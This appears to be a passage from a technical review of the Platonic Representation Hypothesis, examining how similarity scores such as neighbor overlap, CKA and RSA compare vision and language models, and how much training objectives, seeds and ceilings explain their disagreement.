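The weighted scores count a shared link fully only if it has the same length in both models. Each model's distances are first divided by their 90th percentile, so a difference in overall scale does not matter. A shared link between inputs i and j then gets the weight

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d^A_{ij}-\log d^B_{ij}|}{\tau}\right)$$

where τ sets the tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one model counts as 0.91 of a link at τ = 1 and 0.39 at τ = 0.1, but less than a ten-thousandth at τ = 0.01.

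The table gives the average calibrated score as a share of the unweighted one. The last two columns give the trend, measured as the average rank correlation between language-model size and score within a family.

| Tolerance | Local score kept | Global score kept | Local trend | Global trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths ignored | 100% | 100% | 0.913 | 0.770 |
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 0.735 | 0.645 |
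| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 0.376 | 0.388 |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.269 | 0.353 |
| τ = 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.351 | 0.319 |
| τ = 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.293 | 0.128 |

The local and global scores fall almost in parallel. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* infers that the important distinction is between which items are neighbors and how far apart they are, not between local and global structure. The pattern was much the same with other percentiles for the rescaling, with cosine similarity instead of distance, with distances adjusted for the local shape of the data, and on 143 pairs of video and language models.

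The percentages fall roughly as we would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by about 16% on average, with small differences more common than large ones. That would leave 86%, 38% and 5.9% of the score at the first three tolerances. Once the tolerance is far below the typical difference, making it ten times stricter cuts the score about tenfold, whichever models are compared. The 5.8% therefore means that few links match to within about 1%, and there was no reason to expect such close matches from separately trained networks.

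Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether 16% is a large difference. The calibration re-pairs the inputs, which destroys most of the shared links along with their lengths, so it cannot show whether the lengths of the links two models share agree better than chance. Shuffling the lengths among the shared links would test that.

The paper acknowledges that a stricter tolerance has to lower the scores, and it relies mainly on the weakening trend. The rank correlation dropped significantly at both scales, for language-model size and for vision-model size. It would have stayed the same if the stricter tolerance had multiplied every score by the same factor.

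At the strictest tolerances, this could be mostly noise. With an overlap of 0.15, two models share about 1,500 neighbor links, so a score reduced to 0.08% is equivalent to roughly one link. The drop at τ = 0.1 is more convincing, because the remaining weight is equivalent to about 600 links and the local trend for language models has fallen from 0.913 to 0.376. Larger language models share more neighbors with vision models, but the lengths of those shared links do not seem to match better. Larger vision models did gain agreement under a moderate requirement on length, since their trend at τ = 0.1 was still 0.707 locally and 0.722 globally, compared with 0.755 and 0.889 when lengths were ignored.

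### How much of a spanning tree is local

Shi and colleagues reply that spanning-tree overlap mostly measures neighbor overlap. If no two distances are equal, every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbor. If a tree left out one of these links, adding it would close a loop containing a longer link from the same input. Removing that longer link would give a shorter tree, so the original was not the shortest.

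Nearest-neighbor links make up at least half of any tree. In the five-photograph example, they are three of the four links in each tree, including both links that the trees share. The only link between an animal and a vehicle differs from one tree to the other.

Across 136 pairs of vision and language models tested on 2,047 inputs, Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbor links made up a median of 87.5% of the shared tree links at the middle layers and 88.9% at the last layers. At those layers, spanning-tree overlap was only 1.20 and 1.32 times neighbor overlap at k = 1, respectively. The correlation of 0.968 is therefore unsurprising, and the tree score could rise with model size even if only its local part were improving.

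The 88% figure is only slightly above what a random selection of a language model's links would give, because nearest-neighbor links make up 84–85% of its whole tree. Two models shared nearest-neighbor links at only 1.25 to 1.40 times the rate at which they shared the rest. Shi and colleagues set a rule in advance for deciding whether the tree score was mostly local, but they acknowledge that two of its three conditions were almost certain to hold. The third depended on whether overlap on links other than nearest-neighbor ones grew with model size.

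The remaining links, which Shi and colleagues call bridges, test global structure better. The median overlap on bridges was 0.016 at the middle layers and 0.035 at the last, compared with about 0.001 by chance, and it was significant for 93% and 100% of pairs respectively. The models therefore share some structure beyond nearest neighbors, although "global" may be too strong a word for it. There are about 310 bridges among 2,047 inputs, so the groups they connect have six or seven members on average, and many of these groups may be next to each other.

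It is unclear whether bridge overlap grows with model size. Across the five sizes of BLOOMZ, the trend was −0.16 at the middle layers and 0.57 at the last, neither of them significant. On 1,024 inputs, the last-layer trend was 0.72, which would have counted as evidence of global convergence without the correction for multiple tests. The average pair shared only about five bridges at the middle layers and eleven at the last, too few to settle the question.

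### A different scale or a different order

Two models' distances could differ in a fairly harmless way if one model compressed long distances and stretched short ones but kept their order. Gröger and colleagues suggest that different training objectives and architectures produce different distance scales but preserve the relative order of neighbors. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen with two contrastive objectives in an idealised setting.

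They then checked whether it describes the pretrained models. For each of the 136 pairs of models, they took the squared distances between all pairs of 1,024 inputs in both models and fitted one model's distances to the other's with increasingly flexible functions. The table gives the median share of the discrepancy that each step removed.

| What the fit allows | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
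| One common factor | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| Also an added constant (a straight line) | 19.0% | 14.8% |
| Any curve that preserves order | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| A separate curve for each input | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Left unexplained | 10.2% | 12.3% |

An order-preserving curve explained about 0.1% or less of the discrepancy beyond what a straight line explained, and for every pair the figure stayed below the 10% threshold set in advance. Each curve was scored on the same distances it was fitted to, which can only exaggerate how much it explains. An uneven distance scale is therefore not the main reason these models' distances differ.

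The large shares in the first two rows are weak evidence of agreement. If distances average 1 in one model and 0.5 in the other, multiplying by 0.5 removes most of the discrepancy even when the individual distances are unrelated. The discrepancy left after fitting a straight line is what matters here, and more than three quarters of it is scatter that remains even with a separate curve for each input. Pairs of inputs at the same distance in model A are at various distances in model B, so the models also differ in which pairs are closer.

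The added constant also affects the tests of length. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* allows for a common factor but not for a constant, which changes short distances proportionally more than long ones. Suppose a neighbor in model A is at a squared distance of 0.4 and the 90th percentile of squared distances is 1. If model B adds 0.3 to every squared distance, these become 0.7 and 1.3. After rescaling by the 90th percentile, the unsquared distance to the neighbor is 16% longer in model B, although both models rank the distances in the same order. Some of the measured mismatch in lengths could come from such a constant. Removing the best straight-line fit before comparing lengths would show how much.

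Whether that mismatch matters depends on what "a shared representation" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic Representation Hypothesis until its proponents specify which differences between representations they will ignore. According to the paper, models with different widths, tokenizers and objectives generally cannot agree exactly on absolute distances. A claim of convergence has to at least allow distances to differ by a common factor, and each further difference it allows makes the claim easier to satisfy.

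### Measuring agreement on order

Comparing the order of distances is a middle ground between comparing neighbors and comparing the distances themselves. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose two scores for it. The triplet index is the share of cases in which both models agree on whether input i is closer to j or to k. The quadruplet index measures the same kind of agreement on which of two separate pairs of inputs is closer together.

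For both scores, 0.8 means that the models agree on 80% of the comparisons, and the chance level is about 1/2 for any number of inputs or neurons. A single outlier has little influence. Moving one of 1,024 inputs arbitrarily far away changes the triplet index by at most 0.003 but can lower CKA from 1 to nearly 0. Soares and colleagues also prove that, without ties, the triplet index is 1 exactly when neighbor overlap is 1 at every k. The index therefore covers every neighborhood size, though most triplets involve inputs that are not close neighbors.

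In earlier work, Koepke and colleagues found a Spearman RSA of 0.55 between vision and language models on ImageNet photographs with detailed captions. If the distances were roughly normally distributed, the models would agree on which of two distances is longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is substantial agreement, but the orders are still far from identical, so the models differ in more than the scale of their distances.

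Even a close match in distances would not guarantee the same neighbors here. For that, the gap between an input's tenth and eleventh neighbors must be more than twice the largest change in its distances. Shi and colleagues found that the typical gap was about 0.2% of the required size, and no input met the condition. These models do share some neighbors, which must be because their distances typically differ by much less than the largest change.

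The distances that vision and language models share are still useful. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues (2026), who matched images to captions without any paired examples by rotating one model's representations to align with the other's. On COCO photographs, this found roughly the right region, but usually not the right caption. The correct caption ranked behind 15% of the candidates on average, compared with 50% for guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, which learned from paired images and captions.

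## Isolating the effect of the training objective

Vision and language models represent distances between inputs differently, but their training objectives may not be the cause. DINOv2 and LLaMA also differ in data, modality and architecture, and any of these could lower their similarity score. Most published pairs have this problem, including many within one modality. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims that objectives matter less as models improve, and testing this claim requires models that differ only in their objective.

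### The comparison needed

The cleanest design uses four models with the same architecture and training set, two trained with objective A and two with objective B. Each model has its own random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. The experimenter runs all four on the same evaluation set and computes a similarity score for every pair at the same layer. The two same-objective pairs differ only in seed, so their scores show how much disagreement arises without any change of objective. Comparing them with the scores of the four mixed pairs shows how much disagreement the objective adds.

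Suppose pairs of models trained on different objectives score 0.60. If pairs trained on the same objective score 0.62, the objective makes almost no difference to the score, even though 0.60 looks like substantial disagreement. If they score 0.95, most of the disagreement comes from the objective.

The seed control matters because changing only the seed can produce representations that differ in important ways. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) trained 278 models with different seeds on synthetic geometry problems about cities. The models reached similar losses, but after further training on a new task, how well they generalised varied by a factor of seven. Training a model that generalised poorly to copy the representation of one that generalised well transferred the advantage, but training it to copy the better model's outputs did not. With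 this much variation, a single pair of seeds may give a misleading baseline.

In language models, part of the architecture has to change with the objective. A next-token predictor must not have access to the tokens it is about to predict, so each token's vector can only use context from earlier tokens. A masked language model fills in hidden tokens and can use context from both sides. Comparing the two therefore measures the combined effect of the objective and the restriction on context.

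### Masked and causal training in French encoders

One of the few language-model studies with both a change of objective and a seed control comes from biomedical text. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, started from ModernCamemBERT, a French masked language model with 22 layers and about 150 million parameters. They trained three copies of it further:

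- The first copy predicted the next token (causal training) for 10 billion tokens, then returned to masked training for 1 billion.
- The second copy had masked training throughout, on the same text and with the same schedule.
- The third copy repeated the second's training with another seed but the same data order. Only the choice of hidden tokens and the dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, differed.

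They ran the models on 500 clinical texts, averaged the vectors of each text's tokens, and computed linear CKA between corresponding layers. They reported 1 − CKA, which they call divergence. It was 56.5% between the causal and masked copies (CKA 0.435) and 49.7% between the two masked copies (CKA 0.503). The causal phase therefore added 6.8 percentage points, or 12% of the 56.5% divergence, and a new seed alone would have produced the other 88%.

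The effect was concentrated in the early layers. In layers 0 to 7, the causal and masked copies diverged 5 to 44 times as much as the two masked copies did. In the middle and deep layers, the ratio was close to 1. The difference changed by only 0.6 points over 8 billion additional tokens of masked training.

Touchent and de la Clergerie conclude that the causal phase mainly affects the low layers. The evidence for an effect there is good, but the evidence that there is little effect elsewhere is much weaker. If 49.7% is the average divergence between seeds over the 22 layers, and the low layers barely differ between seeds, the other 14 layers must diverge by around 75%. Divergence between the causal and masked copies would normally stay below 100%, so its ratio to the seed divergence in those layers could hardly exceed 1.3, however large the objective's effect.

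A seed divergence that high is strange for models that started from the same weights and were trained on the same texts in the same order. A few neurons with very large activations may dominate CKA in the deeper layers.

An experiment that did not rely on CKA supports the finding for the low layers. When Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers 0 to 7 during the causal phase, the model's average score on eight biomedical tasks fell from 61.6 to 59.3, close to the masked copy's 58.9. When they froze layers 8 to 14 instead, the score was 61.2. Most of the benefit of causal training therefore depended on changes in the low layers.

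The experiment probably underestimates how much the two objectives can make models differ, because the causal copy began and ended with masked training. It measures the effect that remains after a temporary change of objective. With only one seed pair, the uncertainty in the 6.8 points is unknown.

A larger model with 350 million parameters diverged more, by 67.2%. If scale made objectives matter less, we would expect it to diverge less. But the larger model also trained on two and a half times as many tokens, and its divergence between seeds could be higher too.

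The order of the objectives may also matter. Touchent and de la Clergerie gave Gemma-3, a small next-token predictor, a phase of masked training and then returned it to causal training, and the divergence was only 26.3%. They suggest that causal training erases more of the effects of earlier training because it provides a training signal at every token, while their final masked phase provided one at only 15% of tokens. They call this result exploratory because Gemma-3 comes from a different model family and the comparison used a different language.

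### Matched encoders, decoders and diffusion models

Models trained from scratch, such as the Ettin suite released with *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), would give a cleaner comparison. The suite pairs an encoder trained on masked-token prediction with a decoder trained on next-token prediction, at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair have the same data, architecture and training recipe.

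The objective affects what these models do well. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion, even after the decoder had extra masked training. Decoders did better on text generation tasks.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) also kept the data and training budget fixed in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* They found that next-token training followed by masked training produced better encoders than masked training alone.

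These performance differences show that the objective matters, but not how much of the geometry changes. Two models could represent most inputs similarly and differ only in a few directions that a task depends on. Computing CKA and neighbor overlap for the Ettin pairs would help measure the change, and comparing the scores across model sizes would show whether encoders and decoders become more alike as they grow. The suite has only one model for each size and objective, so separating the effect of the objective from seed variation would also require training copies with new seeds.

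*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) used PWCCA to compare transformers trained for translation with ones trained for language modelling. PWCCA is highly sensitive to seeds, so it needs a seed control even more than CKA does.

Diffusion language models offer another contrast with next-token prediction. They start from a sequence of noise or hidden tokens and refine the whole sequence over several steps. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) studies three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch; Qwen2.5, a next-token predictor; and Dream, a diffusion model whose training started from Qwen2.5's weights.

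In LLaDA, the cosine similarity between each token's vectors in consecutive layers stayed above 0.95 through the first 13 layers, so those layers changed the vectors' directions very little. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau. LLaDA also kept 94% of its score on school mathematics problems with six layers skipped, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42% with four skipped.

Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to the diffusion objective, but LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also had different training data. They found only one diffusion model of this size trained from scratch, LLaDA, and one model is too few to separate the effect of its objective from its other peculiarities. In addition, their measure compares layers within a model, so two models could have identical profiles and still represent the same captions in unrelated ways.

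Dream's profile closely followed Qwen2.5's despite the diffusion training. This suggests that the starting weights can still influence a model after the objective changes.

### High similarity from shared starting weights

The highest similarity between models with different objectives is between language models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of for predicting text. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found a CKA above 0.998 between the two versions, for three models and three kinds of input.

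A high CKA between the two versions of each model is not evidence of convergence, because both start from the same weights and their CKA is exactly 1 before reinforcement learning begins. Training then changes the weights very little. In Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, the total change was 0.03% of the weights' overall size, and only about 4% of the individual weights changed by more than 1%.

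Before reinforcement learning, the models went through mid-training, which was further training on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text. In the two models that Runwal and colleagues analysed, mid-training moved the weights 580 and 370 times as far as reinforcement learning did. A CKA of 0.998 after reinforcement learning may therefore reflect how little that stage changed the model, whatever the objective.

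To separate these explanations, one could continue text training from the same starting model until the weights had moved as far as they do under reinforcement learning. If CKA again stayed at 0.998, one could infer nothing specific about the objective from the high score. Evidence of convergence would require models that start out different and become more alike, such as two models with independent random starting weights and different objectives.

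The result also shows that behaviour can change a lot with little change in CKA, since Granite-3.3's average score on a set of reasoning benchmarks rose from 29.5 to 41.8 during reinforcement learning.

Shared starting weights are less of a problem in the French study because all three copies started from the same model. The shared weights could raise the CKA of both pairs, but they can't explain why the causal copy diverged more in the low layers.

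### Vision models with different objectives

Vision researchers have been comparing objectives for longer. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak for the claim that networks trained on different objectives learn similar representations. That paper used stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and checks whether the combination still works. This tests whether the second network can use the first one's representation. The connecting layer can rearrange the representation's geometry, so successful stitching doesn't imply a high CKA.

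In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues made a much larger comparison, computing linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. They sorted the models into three groups: supervised models trained to classify images, self-supervised models trained without labels, and image-text models such as CLIP.

Ciernik and colleagues mainly measured whether the relative similarities between models are consistent across datasets. For example, if DINOv2 is closer to a masked autoencoder than to CLIP on photographs of flowers, is the same true on medical scans? For each pair of datasets, they correlated the CKA values of all the model pairs on one dataset with those on the other. The average correlation was 0.756.

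Consistency was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between image-text and supervised models. Architecture had little effect on consistency, and model size had somewhat more. CKA itself was highest among image-text models, which is compatible with the consistency result because CKA values within a group of models can be moderate and still rank in the same order on every dataset.

This is good evidence that the training objective helps predict which models will resemble each other, but weaker evidence that it causes the resemblance. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was supervised. CLIP-like models might be alike because they learn to match images with captions or because they were all trained on enormous collections of web images. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. An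 additional analysis controlled for architecture and model size, but that doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

The link between similarity and performance also depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. On datasets with a single kind of content, such as flowers, no pairs were both accurate and dissimilar. Testing only on flowers could therefore suggest that good models converge whatever their objective, while testing only on ImageNet could suggest the opposite.

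*MOSAIC* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models for analysing microscope images of tissue. Sharing an objective raised similarity by 0.076 on average, compared with 0.051 for sharing a type of architecture. The effect of sharing an objective was positive for all six groups of images and all seven scores.

Training objective and architecture again overlap, because in one dataset the only supervised model was also the only purely convolutional one. Under distance-based scores, Virchow and Virchow2, the only pair with exactly the same architecture, were less similar than other pairs with the same type of objective. This is evidence against the idea that architecture determines geometry, though from only one pair.

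Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for such results. In their statistical model, each input has a short list of attributes, such as "animal" or "outdoors", and the list is the same for every neural network. A network represents the input as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. The training objective influences both the weights and the directions. For example, training a network to match images with captions might give a large weight to the kind of object, while training it to fill in hidden patches might give more weight to texture. Networks trained on the same objective would then weight the attributes similarly, and their representations would have more similar geometry.

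Bangachev and colleagues' model also predicts that strong networks share neighborhoods even when their objectives differ, because an input's nearest neighbors are roughly the ones that share the most attributes with it. They show that the model is consistent with the results of Ciernik and colleagues, but they did not test it by changing only the objective.

### Two objectives with the same order but different distances

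Shi and colleagues prove that two objectives can lead to different distances even with identical data and unlimited training examples. Their theorem concerns contrastive learners like those in the idealised argument for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive loss, trains a model to pick an input's true partner, such as another crop of the same photograph, from a set of candidates. At the optimum, the inner product of the vectors for inputs a and b follows their pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b)). The spectral contrastive loss instead makes the inner product match the ratio without the logarithm. Both losses therefore lead models to represent the same relation between inputs, but InfoNCE does so on a logarithmic scale.

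The theorem assumes a finite set of inputs with a true table of similarities, K, whose diagonal entries are all 1. The probability that b is the partner of a is proportional to

$$P(b)\,e^{K_{ab}/t}$$

where t is a positive number called the temperature. The theorem also requires the sum of these terms over all b to be the same for every a. As the number of training examples grows, the InfoNCE learner recovers K. The spectral learner, after scaling its vectors to length 1, recovers exp((K − 1)/t). If D is the squared distance between two inputs for the first learner, the squared distance for the second is

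$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

This function always increases with D, but it flattens out. At a temperature of 0.3, squared distances of 0.2, 1 and 2 become 0.57, 1.62 and 1.93. The order is the same, but the largest is now 3.4 times the smallest, down from 10 times.

CKA between learners with different objectives therefore settles below 1 however much data there is, even though their distances are in exactly the same order. Two learners with the same objective end up with the same distances, so the remaining difference comes from the objective.

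The theorem limits the idealised argument for convergence. Two contrastive learners that reach their optimum on the same data have the same table of inner products only if their losses recover the same function of the ratio.

### The simulation

Shi and colleagues first tested the theorem in a simulation that met its assumptions, with 256 inputs and a temperature of 0.3. They solved the InfoNCE and spectral problems almost exactly on separate random samples and formed 96 pairs, each with one InfoNCE learner and one spectral learner. For a subset of eight inputs, they checked whether the two learners ranked all 28 pairwise distances in the same order.

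| Training examples | Pairs with exactly the same order |
|---|---|
| Up to 2²⁸ (about 270 million) | 0 of 96 |
| 2³¹ (2.1 billion) | 7 of 96 |
| 2³⁴ (17 billion) | 94 of 96 |
| 2³⁷ and 2⁴⁰ | 96 of 96 |

Before running the simulation, they predicted that 90% of pairs would agree at about 2^33.75 examples, which fits these results well. The numbers are so large because the test is strict, and two nearly equal distances in the wrong order are enough to fail it.

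Neighborhoods became similar much sooner. With about a million examples, neighbor overlap at k = 10 was 0.763 for mixed pairs, compared with 0.806 for two InfoNCE learners and 0.735 for two spectral learners. Changing the objective therefore reduced overlap no more than drawing a new sample did.

The distances continued to differ as the theorem predicts. At 2⁴⁰ examples, CKA between the two objectives' representations was 0.859, almost exactly the predicted limit. When Shi and colleagues reversed the distortion in the spectral learner's distances, the largest discrepancy fell from 0.348 to 0.0006 of the average distance.

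These results confirm the mathematics and the prediction about sample size, but the simulated learners are not neural networks. They can represent any valid table of similarities, and they find the best one.

### The trained networks

Before starting their experiment, Shi and colleagues recorded a prediction that the two objectives would agree on the order of distances and disagree only on the distances themselves. The prediction failed when they trained actual networks. They trained 64 networks with each objective, all with the same architecture, on CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of small images similar to CIFAR-10. Each network saw five million images, counting repeats, drawn from a set of either 50,000 or 500,000 different ones.

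The table gives the average neighbor overlap at k = 10 on 2,048 new images for networks trained on 500,000 images. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.005.

| Pair of networks | Neighbor overlap |
|---|---|
| Both InfoNCE | 0.715 |
| Both spectral | 0.640 |
| One of each | 0.313 |

Networks trained on different objectives differed even in which images were neighbors. On all ten criteria that Shi and colleagues tested, each of the 64 mixed-objective pairs was less similar than every same-objective pair. The criteria included neighbors, spanning trees, the order of all distances, and CKA.

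A change in the scale of distances explained little of this. In the median pair of networks, a straight line was first fitted from one network's squared distances to the other's, and the best increasing curve then removed only 15% of the remaining discrepancy. The same method removed 100% in a check where one set of distances was an exact increasing function of the other. The objective had changed which images the networks treated as similar, as well as the distances between images.

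The failure has several possible causes. The networks represented each image with 128 numbers, far too few to encode an arbitrary table of similarities for so many images. The spectral networks had to keep their vectors at a fixed length, which the theorem does not assume. Training paired each image only with another crop of the same image, so the pairs contained no direct information about how closely two different images were related. The networks had to get this from their architecture and the way they learned.

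The spectral networks also spread their representations over fewer directions, with an effective dimension of about 12, compared with 68 for InfoNCE. The distortion in the theorem would instead have spread the variance over more directions.

Even the temperature made a large difference. In the theorem, lowering InfoNCE's temperature only rescales the distances, which doesn't affect CKA. In the trained networks, neighbors differed by more than the preset threshold in every pair with temperatures of 0.2 and 0.5, but agreed between networks with the same temperature. Shi and colleagues suggest that the spectral loss may behave roughly like InfoNCE at a temperature of about 1, which would put all three settings on one temperature scale. Either way, two networks may need the same temperature to count as having the same objective.

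Training on 500,000 different images instead of 50,000 raised neighbor overlap between networks with different objectives by only 0.0125, compared with a gap of more than 0.3 between mixed and same-objective pairs. This shows that changing the objective can greatly reduce neighbor overlap even when data and architecture are held fixed. The networks were small, though, so the result doesn't rule out the prediction of Bangachev and colleagues that strong networks share neighborhoods.

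### How much of the gap the objective explains

The disagreement between two models is 1 minus their similarity score. A rough estimate of the objective's contribution is the disagreement between models trained on different objectives minus the disagreement between models trained on the same objective.

| Comparison | Score | Same objective | Different objectives | Share of disagreement due to the objective |
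|---|---|---|---|---|
| French encoders, all layers | CKA | 0.503 | 0.435 | 12% |
| French encoders, layers 0–7 | CKA | – | – | 80–98%, depending on the layer |
| CIFAR-5m networks | Neighbor overlap | 0.68 (average) | 0.313 | 53% |
| Simulation, 2⁴⁰ examples | CKA | almost 1 | 0.859 | almost all |

The shares vary widely partly because the experiments differ in how much same-objective models disagree. In the simulation, these models barely disagree, so even a modest effect of the objective makes up nearly all of the gap. In the French encoders, models trained from two different seeds already disagree so much that the objective can add little. The experiments also use different similarity scores, so the 12% and the 53% don't show that objectives matter more for images than for text.

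None of these figures apply to the overlap of 0.16 between vision and language models, because those models differ in modality as well as objective. One way to isolate the objective's effect would be to compare one language model with several vision models that share an architecture and training photographs but have different objectives. The published comparisons don't do this, so CLIP's lead over other vision models, for example, could come from either its objective or the captions in its training data.

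For language models, the most useful missing experiment would be to train encoders, decoders and diffusion models from scratch on the same text, with several seeds for each. It should include several model sizes, because the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about what happens as models improve. A rising similarity score between models with different objectives would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis. If the score for those pairs rose from 0.4 to 0.6 while the score for same-objective pairs rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the models would all be getting more alike, but the gap due to the objective would have tripled.

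## What score would count as sharing a representation

No fixed similarity score, such as 0.8, can mark the point at which two models share a representation. A CKA of 0.6 may be the highest that two models of a certain kind can reach, or it may be lower than two untrained networks would score on the same inputs. A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 is also hard to judge without knowing how much higher the score could have gone.

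Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared language models that had each learned only one language. They gave each pair of models the same sentences in translation and computed CKA at the last layer. On one set of sentences, with the same models and layer, CKA averaged over 36 pairs was 0.72 when they averaged the vectors of a sentence's tokens, 0.78 when they gave later tokens more weight, and 0.38 when they compared single words with their translations. After shuffling, the scores were 0.15 and 0.17 for whole sentences and 0.03 for words.

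A fixed threshold can count untrained models as sharing a representation while rejecting trained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between randomly initialised ones, so a threshold of 0.8 would have this result.

Different scores also need different thresholds. Koepke and colleagues measured a CKA of 0.82 but an RSA of 0.64 between vision and language models on the Wikipedia images with long generated captions. Interpreting either value requires a chance level and a ceiling, both computed with the same score on the same inputs.

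### Building a ceiling

The most direct ceiling comes from training each model again with another seed. For CKA, RSA and neighbor overlap, one can prove that seed pairs set an upper limit. Take the centred Gram matrix of every training run of model A and scale it to length 1. The CKA of two runs is then the inner product of their matrices, so the average CKA between independent runs of A is the squared length of A's average matrix. The same holds for model B. The average CKA between a run of A and a run of B is the inner product of the two average matrices, which cannot exceed the product of their lengths:

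$$s_{AB}\le\sqrt{s_{AA}\,s_{BB}}$$

Here s_AA and s_BB are the average scores between seeds of the same model, and s_AB is the average score between the two models. RSA uses the standardised lists of dissimilarities in place of the Gram matrices, and neighbor overlap uses the table of zeros and ones that marks each input's neighbors. The limit applies to averages, so a single pair can exceed it. It also requires fixed layers, and it does not cover the Procrustes score, because the best rotation changes from pair to pair.

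Shi and colleagues' experiments with two contrastive objectives show how to use this limit. In their simulation, learners with the same objective had neighbor overlaps of 0.806 for one objective and 0.735 for the other, which set a limit of 0.770 for pairs with different objectives. Those pairs reached 0.763, or 99% of the limit. In the trained CIFAR-5m networks, the limit was 0.676, and pairs with different objectives reached 0.313, or 46% of it.

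Neuroscientists use the same formula to compute a noise ceiling. Brain recordings are noisy, so the same photograph produces somewhat different responses each time a person sees it. If the dissimilarity matrices from two repetitions correlate at 0.6, even a perfect model of the brain area would correlate with one repetition at only √0.6, or about 0.77, on average. A model that scores 0.70 has reached 90% of that ceiling. When several people see the same photographs, researchers often estimate how well a model could match a typical person by correlating each person's dissimilarity matrix with the average of the others.

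A neural network gives practically the same activations every time it receives an input, so it has almost no measurement noise. Separate training runs are more like separate people. In the first kind of brain study, dividing by the ceiling corrects for measurement error, which was never part of the brain's representation. Two seeds, however, may differ in what they represent, and dividing by the seed ceiling corrects for that difference as if it were measurement error.

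Most large vision and language models have been trained from only one seed, so researchers can't measure a seed ceiling. Instead, they use the similarity between different models of the same modality, such as two vision models from different families, as a reference point. This score is useful but isn't a mathematical limit, since a vision model and a language model could in principle agree better than two poorly chosen vision models. It also depends on the choice of family, and two sizes of DINOv2 will usually agree more than DINOv2 and CLIP.

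### Seed pairs of language models

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) compared one of the larger sets of seed pairs for language models, although the models are tiny. They trained transformers to predict the next token in sequences from a formal grammar that resembles Python code. For each setting, they trained 30 copies from different random starting weights and computed linear CKA for all 435 pairs. They did this for the outputs of the attention blocks, which let a token draw on earlier tokens, and of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

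| Models trained with different seeds | Where the vectors came from | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar models, two layers | Attention blocks, average over layers | 0.25–0.26 |
| Grammar models, two layers | Feed-forward blocks, average over layers | 0.54 |
| Grammar models, four layers | Attention blocks, average over layers | 0.25 |
| Grammar models, four layers | Feed-forward blocks, average over layers | 0.47 |
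| French masked encoders | Average over 22 layers | 0.50 |

The French encoders are the two masked copies that Touchent and de la Clergerie compared on 500 clinical texts. Schulz and colleagues instead treated every token position in their evaluation set as an input. Their vectors had at most 20 numbers, so the effective dimension was at most 20, and the chance CKA on 10,000 positions would be at most 0.002. The representations from different seeds are therefore far more similar than chance would produce, but far from identical.

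The training recipe affects these values. When Schulz and colleagues first trained the four-layer models on one part of the grammar for ten epochs, CKA between seeds rose from 0.249 to 0.323 in the attention blocks but changed little in the feed-forward blocks. A ceiling therefore applies only to the recipe and the part of the network where it was measured, and using it for another study's models can give absurd results. For example, the single-language models of Zhou and colleagues had a CKA of 0.78 across languages, well above any ceiling taken from the seed pairs in the table.

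For neighbor overlap, a seed ceiling can come from Shi and colleagues, who compared the middle layers of four pairs of 410-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. At k = 1, 10 and 100, these pairs overlapped more than pairs of different vision models, which overlapped more than vision-language pairs. The Pythia pairs' overlap at k = 10 barely changed between 256 and 16,384 COCO captions, so a small difference in sample size between the ceiling and the score matters less. But four pairs of one small model don't show that other seed pairs are equally stable.

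### The ceilings on ImageNet

Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with 12 language models on the ImageNet validation set. The language models read captions of several lengths that a language model had written for each image. Comparisons between vision models gave one same-modality ceiling, and comparisons between language models reading the same captions gave another. The researchers searched over layers separately for each pair and calibrated every score with 200 shuffles, repeating the search for each shuffle.

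| What they compared | Two vision models | Vision and language, as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | – | 83–92% |
| RSA over all images | about 0.95 within a family, 0.82 across families | 51–58% |
| RSA within each class | – | 77–85% |
| RSA between class averages | 0.94 for the weakest pair | 84% |

The order of distances within classes was just as similar across six language models from different families, with an RSA of 0.94 to 0.98.

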